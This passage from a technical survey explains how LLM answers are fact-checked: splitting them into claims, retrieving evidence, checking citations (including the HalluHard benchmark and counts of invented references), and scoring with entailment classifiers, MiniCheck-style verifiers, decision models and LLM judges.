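A claim can still be ambiguous after a name replaces a pronoun. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Evidence about another person of the same name could support the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Adding "the Swedish footballer" identifies her to the verifier. Also adding her date of birth and club makes the claim harder to support, because few documents about her mention every detail.

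A "molecular fact" is a claim that has a definite meaning on its own and adds as little information as possible to achieve it. Among the versions of a claim that are clear on their own, the splitter should choose the one that the most documents fully support. "Jason Martin, a rugby player" is therefore better than "Jason Martin, a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys", if it still identifies him.

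To find out how often extra context does harm, Gunjal and Durrett rewrote claims from ChatGPT's answers and generated articles that left out one of the added details. For example, they expanded "The album was released in 2018" to identify the album as the compilation "Blackpink in Your Area", and the article confirmed the year without mentioning that the album was a compilation. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of the claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% with SAFE's more restrictive prompt. Human reviewers agreed that the rewriting had added too much in 72.5% and 43.8% of these cases, respectively, or about 10% and 2% of all the claims. Because the articles left out details on purpose, these figures measure how many claims could fail this way, not how many do in ordinary use.

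It is hard to tell from a claim alone whether it has enough context. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but Metropolitansky and Larson took it from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, and a search might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare. The claim that "the court" helped Bush become president by stopping the recount in Florida has enough context even though it doesn't name the court, because only one court fits.

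They therefore test whether the context missing from a claim affects the verdict. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence for each version separately and compare the results. A claim fails if leaving out the context leads to a different verdict. It also fails if the evidence found for the short version doesn't support the full one, since the verifier may then have read about the wrong person. With Google Search, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed, compared with about 78% for each of the other three methods, so decontextualisation remained a weak point for all four.

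### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Early results favoured splitting. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to split Wikipedia sentences into claims and checked the claims against the web pages that the sentences cite. Crowd workers reviewed the splits of 700 sentences and found that 92.3% of the splits covered everything in the sentence and that 97.7% of the resulting claims stated part of it faithfully. In the dataset's development set, which excludes easy cases, the cited pages fully supported 33% of the sentences and partly supported another 55%. A two-way verdict on whole sentences would mark that 55% as unsupported without showing which parts were supported.

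Splitting also helped small verifiers judge sentences more accurately. Kamoi and colleagues scored each claim separately and combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low scores but is less affected by one mistaken score than the minimum is. They measured the chance that a verifier scores a supported sentence above an unsupported one. Splitting raised this chance from 82.0% to 88.0% for a verifier trained only on their data, but only from 88.2% to 89.7% for one with more training. In one test on long paraphrases, splitting lowered it slightly, from 89.5% to 88.8%.

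Splitting answers into claims helped less as verifiers improved. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that it made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance and had mixed results for smaller verifiers. Verification with splitting also cost two to four times as much, so the paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) investigated why the results conflicted. They tested three splitting methods with verifiers of different strengths. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of these tests.

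| Text and verifier | No splitting | Best splitting method | Worst splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences, AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Wikipedia sentences, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia sentences, splitting could help AlignScore, the weaker verifier, but every method made MiniCheck's results worse. On the longer ChatGPT answers, two of the three methods improved MiniCheck's results.

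Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Shorter claims are easier to judge, but each split and each extra search can introduce an error. Let A(whole) and A(split) be the verifier's accuracy on the original text and on the shorter claims. Let e be the chance of a retrieval error when checking the whole text, and E the combined chance of a splitting or retrieval error after decomposition. Then:

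Gain from splitting = A(split) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on shorter claims gains 11 percentage points overall (0.68 − 0.57). A strong verifier whose accuracy rises only from 88% to 92% loses about 5 points (0.782 − 0.836). Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error rates, so the formula explains the pattern but cannot be used to predict the result for a particular system.

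One experiment tested how the number of claims affects F1, using texts of one to nine sentences that GPT-4o split into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims was never larger than the number of sentences. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise argues that a fixed splitting prompt handles texts poorly when some contain many more facts than others.

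Some of the errors introduced by splitting can be repaired. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o check each set of claims for omissions, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning, then revise it. With FActScore's splitting method and GPT-4o mini as verifier, this revision raised balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% without splitting.

Splitting also works better when each part of a claim has its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, matching evidence to each part raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 percentage points over checking the whole claim at once. Repeating the same evidence for every part made almost no difference on that dataset. On another dataset, adding the parts without their own evidence lowered balanced accuracy by 5.2 points.

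### The cost of working sentence by sentence

An extractor that reads one sentence at a time needs at least one model call per sentence and may miss repetition across the answer. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined the 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from one 19-sentence answer and found 39 extraction faults. The answer explained two kinds of knowledge, and SAFE extracted nearly the same claim from two sentences, as "A priori knowledge is justified using reason" and "A priori knowledge is based on pure reason". It also extracted "There are two types of knowledge", which is too vague to check. The 68% fault rate comes from a single answer, so it is not an estimate for SAFE in general.

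Sentence-by-sentence extraction also misses claims that an answer spreads over several sentences. If an answer describes an automated screening step in one paragraph and a human review in the next, no single sentence states that the process has two steps. VeriScore's window of neighbouring sentences helps resolve pronouns, but it is too short to capture claims spread across paragraphs.

FaStfact extracts claims from chunks of several sentences instead of one sentence at a time. A 30-sentence answer split into chunks of 10 needs three extraction calls instead of 30. The whole process used an average of 5,615 tokens per answer, compared with 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE. Part of this saving comes from skipping the search when the extracting model gives a verdict with high confidence, so those verdicts rest on what the model learned in training instead of retrieved evidence.

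FaStfact's claim counts came closest to the human counts when the model read the answer in chunks of at least 28 sentences. On average, FaStfact differed from the human count by 3.4 claims per answer, compared with 7.3 for VeriScore and 14.3 for SAFE. However, the human counts are probably biased towards FaStfact's way of splitting answers, because the annotators made their lists by correcting its output and left most of it unchanged.

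### When to check a whole sentence or answer

A strong verifier usually does better with a short sentence left whole, as MiniCheck did on the Wikipedia sentences. Verifiers that reason at length may not need splitting even for complicated claims. *QuanTemp* (2024) reported that splitting improved macro-F1 by 31.6% on claims involving numbers, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting such claims into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse. Some of the questions concerned side issues and misled the model's reasoning. The model was also making several attempts at each claim, which already covered its different aspects.

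A sentence should also stay whole when its main point is the connection between its parts. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Evidence may support both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation. Splitting the sentence into only those two claims leaves the causal claim unchecked.

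Splitting still helps with long answers and weaker verifiers. Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) found in *FACTS & EVIDENCE* that their checking tool, which ran on GPT-3.5, performed much worse without the splitting step. With a strong verifier, the main reason to split is to locate the error, since an editor can't tell from a verdict on a whole paragraph which claim to correct.

### Signs of a bad split

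The easiest fault to notice is a claim that cannot be understood on its own. "Headaches are a common side effect of this treatment" does not name the treatment to search for. Boonsanong and colleagues traced 8 of 30 sampled errors in their tool to faulty claims, such as "It is traditionally used to manage conditions such as edema", where "it" meant Java tea. Words like "it", "this" and "the study" are useful warning signs, but a full name can also be ambiguous, as the Jansson example shows.

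A claim that the answer never made is harder to spot because it may be true. In one case, the splitter turned a mention of the Curiosity rover into "NASA's Curiosity rover". In another, the answer reported that some critics disliked the Eiffel Tower, which was built for the 1889 World's Fair, and the extracted claim placed those critics at the fair. If such an addition is false, the splitter's mistake is counted as the model's error. A verifier can catch these additions by checking each claim against the answer, with the question and surrounding text as context. Metropolitansky and Larson did this with a GPT-4o prompt whose labels matched their own on 75 of 80 claims. An older entailment classifier matched their labels on at most 68.

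A splitter should also produce about the same number of claims each time it runs on the same answer, because a change in that number can change the share of supported claims. Claimify reduces this risk by running its selection and disambiguation stages three times and keeping a sentence only if it passes in at least two runs. Changing the method or the model can have a larger effect. Gunjal and Durrett cite averages ranging from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, depending on the splitting method. When Song and colleagues trained a small open model to imitate GPT-4's extraction, only 43.7% of its claims matched GPT-4's word for word, though most of the rest were close in wording. Scores from two models are therefore comparable only if the same splitter, with the same prompt and underlying model, processed both sets of answers.

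## Choosing the evidence

The evidence for checking a claim can come from a document the user supplies with the task, sources cited in the answer, or a search by the checker. A "supported" verdict means something different in each case.

| Source of the evidence | Example | What "supported" means | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the task | An article to summarise | The claim agrees with that document | Whether the document is right |
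| Cited in the answer | A web page linked after a sentence | A reader who opens the link will find support there | Whether better sources disagree |
| Found by the checker | Pages from a web search | At least some of the retrieved text supports the claim | Whether the search missed something, and where the model got the claim |

Only checking against a supplied document purely tests faithfulness. Checking against web search results comes closer to testing factuality, but the verdict depends on how good the search was. A database can serve as evidence in any of these cases, but the checker has to query it instead of reading passages.

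### Scoring a claim against each passage

Older entailment classifiers could read only a few hundred words at once, so they could not take in a long document whole. The usual solution was to split the document D into passages p₁ to pₙ, have the verifier score how strongly each passage supports the claim c, and keep the highest score:

score(c, D) = the largest of s(c, p₁), s(c, p₂), …, s(c, pₙ)

Laban and colleagues used single sentences as passages, took the highest passage score for each summary sentence, and averaged those scores over the summary. Taking the highest score makes sense when one passage is enough to support the claim. If one sentence in a company history gives 2020 as the year a plant closed, hundreds of sentences about other matters shouldn't lower the score.

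The method fails when the support is spread over several passages. Suppose the claim is that a plant closed in 2020. One passage says that the plant opened in 2011, and another says that it closed nine years later. Together they support the claim, but neither is enough alone. A verifier that scores them separately might give them 0.1 and 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would label the claim unsupported.

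Overlapping passages solve this only if the two sentences are close together. Another option is to give the verifier the few highest-scoring passages at once. That works if those passages contain both sentences, but the passage about the opening may rank low because it doesn't mention a closure.

Taking the maximum can also lead the verifier to accept false claims. If one passage dates the closure to 2020 and a later note corrects the year to 2021, the claim that it closed in 2020 still gets a high score from the first passage, and the correction has no effect. Long documents also give the verifier more chances to err. If it wrongly accepts a claim on 1% of irrelevant passages, and these errors are independent, it will accept a false claim about 63% of the time when the document has 100 such passages (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

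### Citation recall and citation precision

When an answer cites sources, the checker can test whether the citations support each statement and whether each citation is needed. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, which measures both.

- Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, read together, fully support. A statement without a citation scores 0.
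- Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation scores 0 if its statement is not fully supported. It also scores 0 if the passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations would be enough without it.

Suppose an answer states that the plant closed in 2020 and cites three passages: the one with the opening date, the one with "nine years later" and one about the plant's workforce. Together they support the statement, so its citation recall is 1. Removing either of the first two would break the support, so both citations count as precise. The workforce passage adds no support, so citation precision is two thirds.

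These measures describe the answer's citations and are different from the precision and recall used to score a verifier. However, ALCE needs a verifier to compute them, so the verifier's errors affect the results.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) applied similar measures to commercial products. People checked answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, which answered search queries and cited web pages. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, but its recall was 58.7%, so about four in ten of its sentences lacked full support. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have worse citations. The products and their models have since changed, so these results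 may not apply to current versions.

### HalluHard: citations in long conversations

In ALCE, the models cited passages from a fixed collection, so the sources existed. A model that cites from memory can also invent a source. HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark, checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. A language model playing the user generates a follow-up question after each answer until the conversation has three turns. Except on coding questions, the prompt tells the model under test to cite a source wherever it relies on one.

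The benchmark requires citations because there is no reference answer to compare open-ended answers with. The judge can look up each cited document and distinguish an invented source from a real one that the answer misreports. This works only if the judge can retrieve the source. The benchmark excludes Gemini with web search because the judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned.

For the legal, research and medical questions, the test used 100 conversations per subject and sampled up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. Sampling a fixed number keeps a model that writes long answers from dominating the results. For each claim, an LLM judge takes these steps:

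1. It sets aside statements in which the model admits that it doesn't know or needs to check.
2. It searches for the cited source and compares every detail of the citation with the record it finds.
3. It opens the source, including the full text of PDFs, and checks whether the source supports every part of the claim.

Under the strict matching rules, an answer that dates *Brown v. Board of Education* to 1955 instead of 1954 fails even if it describes the ruling correctly. Partial support also counts as a failure. But the judge doesn't count a claim as a hallucination if a technical fault, such as a blocked page, prevents the check. The strict matching raises the reported hallucination rate, and the treatment of blocked pages may lower it.

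Coding needed a different procedure because an answer may define a function in one place and call it in another. Searching the web for the call alone could make the judge wrongly conclude that the function doesn't exist. The judge instead reads the whole answer and marks it as a failure if it contains a false installation step, import or function call. This part of the test used 200 conversations containing 600 answers.

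The table shows failure rates for the two models that the developers tested both with and without web search at the same reasoning setting. The rates are percentages of claims, except for coding, where they are percentages of answers.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
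| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped most with research and medicine, but with search Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases. GPT-5-nano, the weakest model tested, had an average failure rate of 85.1% without search. All the models came out between August and December 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the figures don't show how well the models of late 2026 perform.

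On research questions, search reduced the rate of invented or wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But the cited source still failed to support the claim in 29.5% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias, which probably explains part of the difference. A checker that only confirms that links work would miss most of these failures.

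Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. Depending on the model, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later in the conversation. Outside coding, failure rates rose over the three turns, probably in part because the models' input included their own earlier mistakes. In coding, failure rates fell as the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

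More reasoning didn't reliably help. On legal cases, 46.2% of Opus 4.5's claims failed at low effort and 44.8% at high effort. Its answers at high effort cited 1,073 different sources, up from 734, but they also gave the judge more claims to check, and the number that failed rose from roughly 550 to 650. So a longer list of sources doesn't mean that an answer is better supported.

### Citations in papers and long reports

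Long reports are harder to check by hand because they may cite dozens of sources, and a few invented ones are easy to miss. An automatic checker can start by confirming that each source exists, which it has to do only once per source. It then has to compare every sentence with the source cited for it.

Checking whether a cited work exists is simple enough to do on a very large scale. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. References to works that don't exist rose sharply after researchers began to use language models widely. The study's conservative estimate for 2025 is 146,932 invented references. The 111 million references also cover other years, so they can't be used as the total for calculating 2025's error rate.

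The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, so removing a few bad papers would not solve the problem. They were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and among small teams and early-career authors. They also disproportionately credited men and scholars who were already prominent. Yin found that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

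Business reports have the same problem. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, described hallucinations in a report from the consulting firm KPMG. Hale also included a warning from GPTZero, which makes AI detectors, that invented citations were becoming more common.

Checking whether cited sources exist can't show how often real sources fail to support the sentences that cite them. In HalluHard, this problem was much more common than bad references, so counting invented references probably catches only a small part of the citation errors in AI-assisted writing.

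### Writing the search query

If the answer cites no sources, the checker has to find evidence itself. It turns each claim into one or more search queries, collects pages, selects the relevant passages and passes them to the verifier. Some systems search once per claim, while others, such as SAFE, let the model read the results of one query before writing the next.

Like the claim, the query has to identify its subject, and it should not assume that the claim is true. For the claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910, a search for "Marie Curie Nobel Prize in Chemistry year" is better than one that includes "1910", because the wrong year could lead to pages about other events or pages that repeat the mistake.

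*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a similar problem with questions. In February 2026, researchers asked models with web search from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI about BBC News reports in six languages. A model has trouble finding the right answer when the question contains a wrong fact, such as a mistaken name. It can also fail because the page it retrieves lacks the necessary fact or is in a language its training didn't cover well. Wrong facts matter even more in claim verification, because every false claim contains one and a query that copies the claim will include it.

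### Search snippets and full pages

VeriScore gives its verifier the snippets, or short extracts, that a search engine returns with its results. This is fast and takes little computation, but a snippet may omit the sentence that settles the claim, or include it and cut off a qualification that follows. Wan and colleagues therefore designed FaStfact to collect full web pages.

Full pages can be difficult to use. Some sites block automatic readers, some pages don't convert cleanly to text, and most of a long page has nothing to do with the claim, so the checker has to find the right passage. Boonsanong and colleagues compared ways of doing this in their checking tool, using answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2 that people had marked for errors. The tool's F1 scores for detecting sentences with errors were 0.46 and 0.47 with BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, and 0.84 and 0.87 with an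 embedding model, which compares passages by meaning.

The choice of passages can therefore matter as much as the choice of verifier. Using more sources per claim also improved the tool's results, but adding text around each relevant sentence made little difference. That result comes from one tool running on GPT-3.5, and newer models may make better use of long extracts.

Boonsanong and colleagues traced 16 of the 30 errors they sampled to retrieval and 6 to the verdict. For a claim that people commonly use Java tea as a diuretic, the tool retrieved a passage about unflavoured black tea, which no verifier could have used to confirm the claim.

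### Sources that disagree or go out of date

A search may return some pages that support a claim and others that contradict it. The simplest response is to count them. Boonsanong and colleagues give every piece of evidence equal weight and calculate a credibility score:

credibility = pieces of evidence that support the claims / all pieces of evidence

If one of three pages supports a claim, the claim's score is 0.33. The tests used a threshold of 0.3, so a sentence containing only that claim would pass even though the other two pages didn't support it. A page that contradicts the claim also affects the score in the same way as one that doesn't mention it.

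Counting the pages that support each answer works badly when pages copy one another. Suppose two news sites repeat a press release that dates a plant's closure to 2020, while an official register dates it to 2021. The count favours 2020 by two to one, even though both articles have the same source. A checker that can trace them to the press release should count them as one.

Checkers can also favour some types of source over others. Boonsanong and colleagues use a model to sort websites into types, such as news, blogs, scientific articles and government sites, and let users exclude types they don't trust. Someone checking medical advice could leave out blogs and social media. HalluHard's legal judge gives priority to official court websites and uses legal databases as secondary confirmation. These preferences help when a source's type is a good indicator of its reliability, but a specialist's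 blog may be more accurate than a hurried news report.

Some sources appear to conflict only because they were written at different times. A page from 2021 may correctly say that a plant is closed, and a page from 2024 may correctly say that it has reopened. The checker shouldn't always prefer the newest page, because a recent article may repeat an old figure, and a claim about 2021 needs evidence about 2021. If the dates and the quality of the sources don't settle the conflict, the checker should report it instead of choosing a side.

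The web also contains mistakes made by language models. The invented references that Yin counted now appear in papers that a search can retrieve. A checker that treats a citation in a paper as proof that the cited work exists could therefore accept an invented source. It should look for the work itself or for a publisher's record of it.

### True claims without evidence

If the only verdicts are "supported" and "unsupported", a true claim whose evidence wasn't found gets the same label as a false one. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 90 of them true, and the verifier never misreads its evidence. If the search finds adequate evidence for 80% of the true claims, the verifier accepts 72 claims and labels the other 28 "unsupported". Of those 28, 18 are true, so almost two thirds of the apparent errors are failures of the search.

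Claims about famous people are easy to confirm, but a true claim about a small company, a local artist or a little-cited paper may have only one good source, which could be behind a paywall or in another language. A model that writes about obscure subjects can therefore appear less accurate than it is.

A verdict of "not enough information" doesn't show why the evidence was missing, so the checker should also record its queries, the pages it opened and any pages it couldn't open. A reviewer can then tell whether a thorough search found nothing or the checker failed to load the relevant page.

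## Reaching a verdict: classifiers, small trained verifiers and LLM judges

The first verifiers were small classifiers borrowed from work on textual entailment. Verifiers now range from models that run on a single graphics card to the largest commercial language models, and one verdict can cost almost 200 times as much as another.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier reads the evidence and the claim together and returns the probabilities that the evidence entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. A checker that needs a two-way verdict uses the entailment probability as its score for "supported". These classifiers were trained mostly on pairs of short sentences, which prepared them poorly for whole documents.

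Researchers tried several ways around this. Laban and colleagues' SummaC, the method that compares single sentences, also had a version that learned how to combine the scores. *TRUE* trained a much larger model, with 11 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts during training). AlignScore, from 2023, has only 355 million parameters but was trained on 4.7 million examples covering several language tasks.

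*MiniCheck* later tested all three on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of documents and claims that people have labelled. AlignScore reached a balanced accuracy of 70.4%, and the better version of SummaC reached 67.9%. The model from *TRUE* did worst, at 61.0%, even though it was the largest of the three.

Such classifiers can miss an unsupported part of a claim when the source covers every topic in the claim. For example, one claim about an interview is that airlines describe weather and labour problems as beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The expert in the interview accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. To notice the error, a verifier has to check whether experts disagree about weather, which the claim doesn't state separately, and combine several of the speakers' sentences.

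### How MiniCheck learned to check every fact

Labelling enough real errors of this kind by hand would have been slow and expensive, so the MiniCheck researchers used GPT-4 to generate about 14,000 training examples, half with each of two methods.

The first method, called claim to document (C2D), starts with a claim that a person wrote and generates evidence for it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
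2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when a reader combines them.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each leaving out one of the sentences. The researchers keep a document as an unsupported example if GPT-4 confirms that the remaining information no longer supports the fact.
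5. The researchers pair each document with shorter claims, made from every combination of the facts, and label each pair.

Suppose the claim is that a plant closed in 2020 and employed 300 people. According to the full document, the plant opened in 2011 and closed nine years later. Its day shift had 180 workers, and its only other shift had 120.

| Document | "Closed in 2020" | "Employed 300 people" | Both facts together |
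|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the opening year | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the second shift | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The three documents share most of their words, so a model that only looks for matching words can't predict the labels. A model has to check both facts and combine the two sentences that support each one. Because the same claim appears with both labels, prior knowledge of whether it is true in the world doesn't help either.

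The second method, document to claim (D2C), starts with articles that people wrote, which are more realistic than the C2D documents:

1. The researchers divide an article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. They assume that these summaries are accurate because the parts are short.
2. They split each summary into facts and combine the facts into shorter claims, as in C2D.
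3. They remove one sentence at a time from the part and check which facts the remaining text still supports. The label for a claim is "supported" only if the text supports every fact in it.
4. They check the same facts against the other two parts of the article, which may give the information in different words or leave some of it out.

The researchers added 21,000 examples from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, choosing ones that earlier models had answered wrongly. The best of the three models they trained, which has 770 million parameters, scored 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 in computing time with MiniCheck and $107 in fees with GPT-4. These were 2024 prices, and GPT-4 is no longer a leading model.

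Both methods contributed to the result. Without the C2D examples the score fell to 72.7%, and without the D2C examples it fell to 71.5%. A model trained on simpler synthetic data, GPT-4's summaries with deliberately inserted errors, scored below chance on held-out C2D examples.

The generated labels were far from perfect. Three of the researchers labelled 80 examples by hand, and their final labels matched the generated ones 80% of the time for C2D and 78% for D2C. Some of the differences were matters of judgement, since the researchers' individual labels matched the final ones only 85% to 88% of the time.

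### Verifiers that have passed MiniCheck

The most direct successor is Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*. Its base model is about ten times as large as its predecessor's, but it uses the same amount of training data, with examples generated by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It can check more than 500 documents a minute on one graphics card.

Other developers trained small verifiers to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *HalluGuard* (2025) did this with a 4-billion-parameter model, and *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) did it with a 1-billion-parameter model.

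In 2026 several companies released decision models, which return a probability for each answer the user allows and write no text. These models include TypeSafe's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef and Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) combined two decision models with a frontier language model, one of the most capable general models available. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system.

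MiniCheck's original score is an average over ten datasets. The LLM-AggreFact benchmark has since gained an eleventh, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, so the table gives both the ten-dataset and eleven-dataset averages where published scores allow.

| Verifier | Parameters | Original ten datasets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (2024) | 0.77 billion | 74.7% | – |
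| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (2024) | 7.7 billion | – | 77.4% |
| HalluGuard-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| ThinknCheck (2026) | 1 billion | – | 78.1% |
| Jev 1.13.0 (2026) | Not given | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| Clef (2026) | 27 billion | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | 27 billion | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore (2026) | Three models | 78.7% | 79.5% |

On the ten shared datasets, the leading systems of late 2026 are about 3 to 4 percentage points ahead of the original MiniCheck. That is a modest gain, since the systems whose size is known are about 35 times as large. ThinknCheck's score isn't fully comparable because Rao and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's development examples, which come from the same datasets as the test examples. The order of the top systems is also uncertain, since Hobbs and Hinson's own score has a 95% confidence interval about two points wide.

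### From a score to a verdict

Most trained verifiers return a score, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. In an example from Bespoke Labs, a document describes students who gather in a library to study for their final exams. The claim that they are preparing for an exam scores 0.984, and the claim that they are on vacation scores 0.011. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

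Raising the threshold catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones. The best setting depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that the evidence supports the claim, A the cost of accepting an unsupported claim and R the cost of rejecting a supported one. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is therefore cheaper when:

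p > A / (A + R)

If accepting an unsupported claim is as bad as rejecting a supported one, the threshold is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

This rule works only if the verifier's scores are accurate probabilities. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Among claims that Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported. On average, its probabilities differed from the observed shares by about 10 percentage points. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found an average difference of only 2 points for a later version of Jev, but on the task of choosing the better of two answers. Accurate probabilities on one task may not carry over to another.

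Choosing the threshold using labelled examples from the intended task is safer. In *MiniCheck*, choosing a separate threshold for each dataset raised one version of SummaC from 62.1% to 71.3%, AlignScore from 70.4% to 72.2% and MiniCheck from 74.7% to 75.1%. It also raised a version of MiniCheck trained without the synthetic examples from 59.9% to 69.1%. Much of the synthetic data's apparent benefit therefore came from making the scores better suited to the standard threshold.

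A threshold should be tested on different examples from the ones used to choose it. A system tested by do Rosario and Atef sent Jev's uncertain claims to a stronger model. It scored 75.8% when they chose and tested the threshold on the same claims, but 74.1% when they used separate claims for each step.

A verifier can also use two thresholds and give no verdict on scores that fall between them. The table shows the results when Do Rosario and Atef required higher confidence for Jev's verdicts. The percentages in the last two columns cover only the claims Jev judged.

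| Claims judged | Accepted claims that the evidence supports | Unsupported claims that Jev accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 82.8% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

At the strictest setting, almost every claim that Jev accepted was supported, but a person or another model would have to judge the remaining 65% of claims.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. A developer writes a prompt with instructions, the evidence, the claim and the allowed verdicts, and a program extracts the verdict from the model's reply. To change how claims are judged, for example by adding a "not enough information" verdict, the developer only has to change the prompt.

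The details of that prompt matter. Do Rosario and Atef told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to use only the evidence and to reject a claim if any important part was missing from the evidence, contradicted by it, exaggerated, or wrong about a number or time. Before publication, they noticed that Jev's instructions also listed wrong names as a reason for rejection, but GPT-6 Astra's did not. Swapped names are a common error in machine-written summaries, so they added the rule to GPT-6 Astra's prompt and repeated the tests.

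Many judges return only a label. OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities behind GPT-6 Astra's words, so developers can't adjust a threshold the way they can with a trained verifier. A judge can be prompted for its confidence in words or numbers, but this may be unreliable. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra by having it choose the better of two answers and give probabilities. Depending on the benchmark, it gave a probability of at least 90% to 25% to 41% of its wrong choices, compared with 12% to 21% for Jev.

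### Known faults of judges

An LLM judge may rely on what it learned in training instead of the evidence. If a document gives 2021 as the year a plant closed but the model learned 2020, it may reject a claim that the document supports. It may also accept a true claim that the document never mentions. Lee and colleagues found this fault when they gave judges false reference answers. GPT-5 showed it much less than GPT-4o, but the test didn't measure how often judges ignore documents. A developer can run a similar test on claims by changing a name or date in the evidence and checking whether the verdict changes.

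Judges can also favour text from their own model family. Li and colleagues cite early work on chatbot answers that found this preference, along with preferences for longer answers and answers in a particular position. Splitting an answer into short claims removes some of the differences in style and length, but not the errors that models of the same family tend to share.

The arrangement of the prompt can also change a verdict. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, three decision models chose between two answers, and swapping the order of the answers changed 11% to 16% of their choices. A developer can reduce this effect by asking in both orders and averaging the results. Surrounding text can also affect the verdict on a single claim, as it did for the Japanese model that Niwa and colleagues tested.

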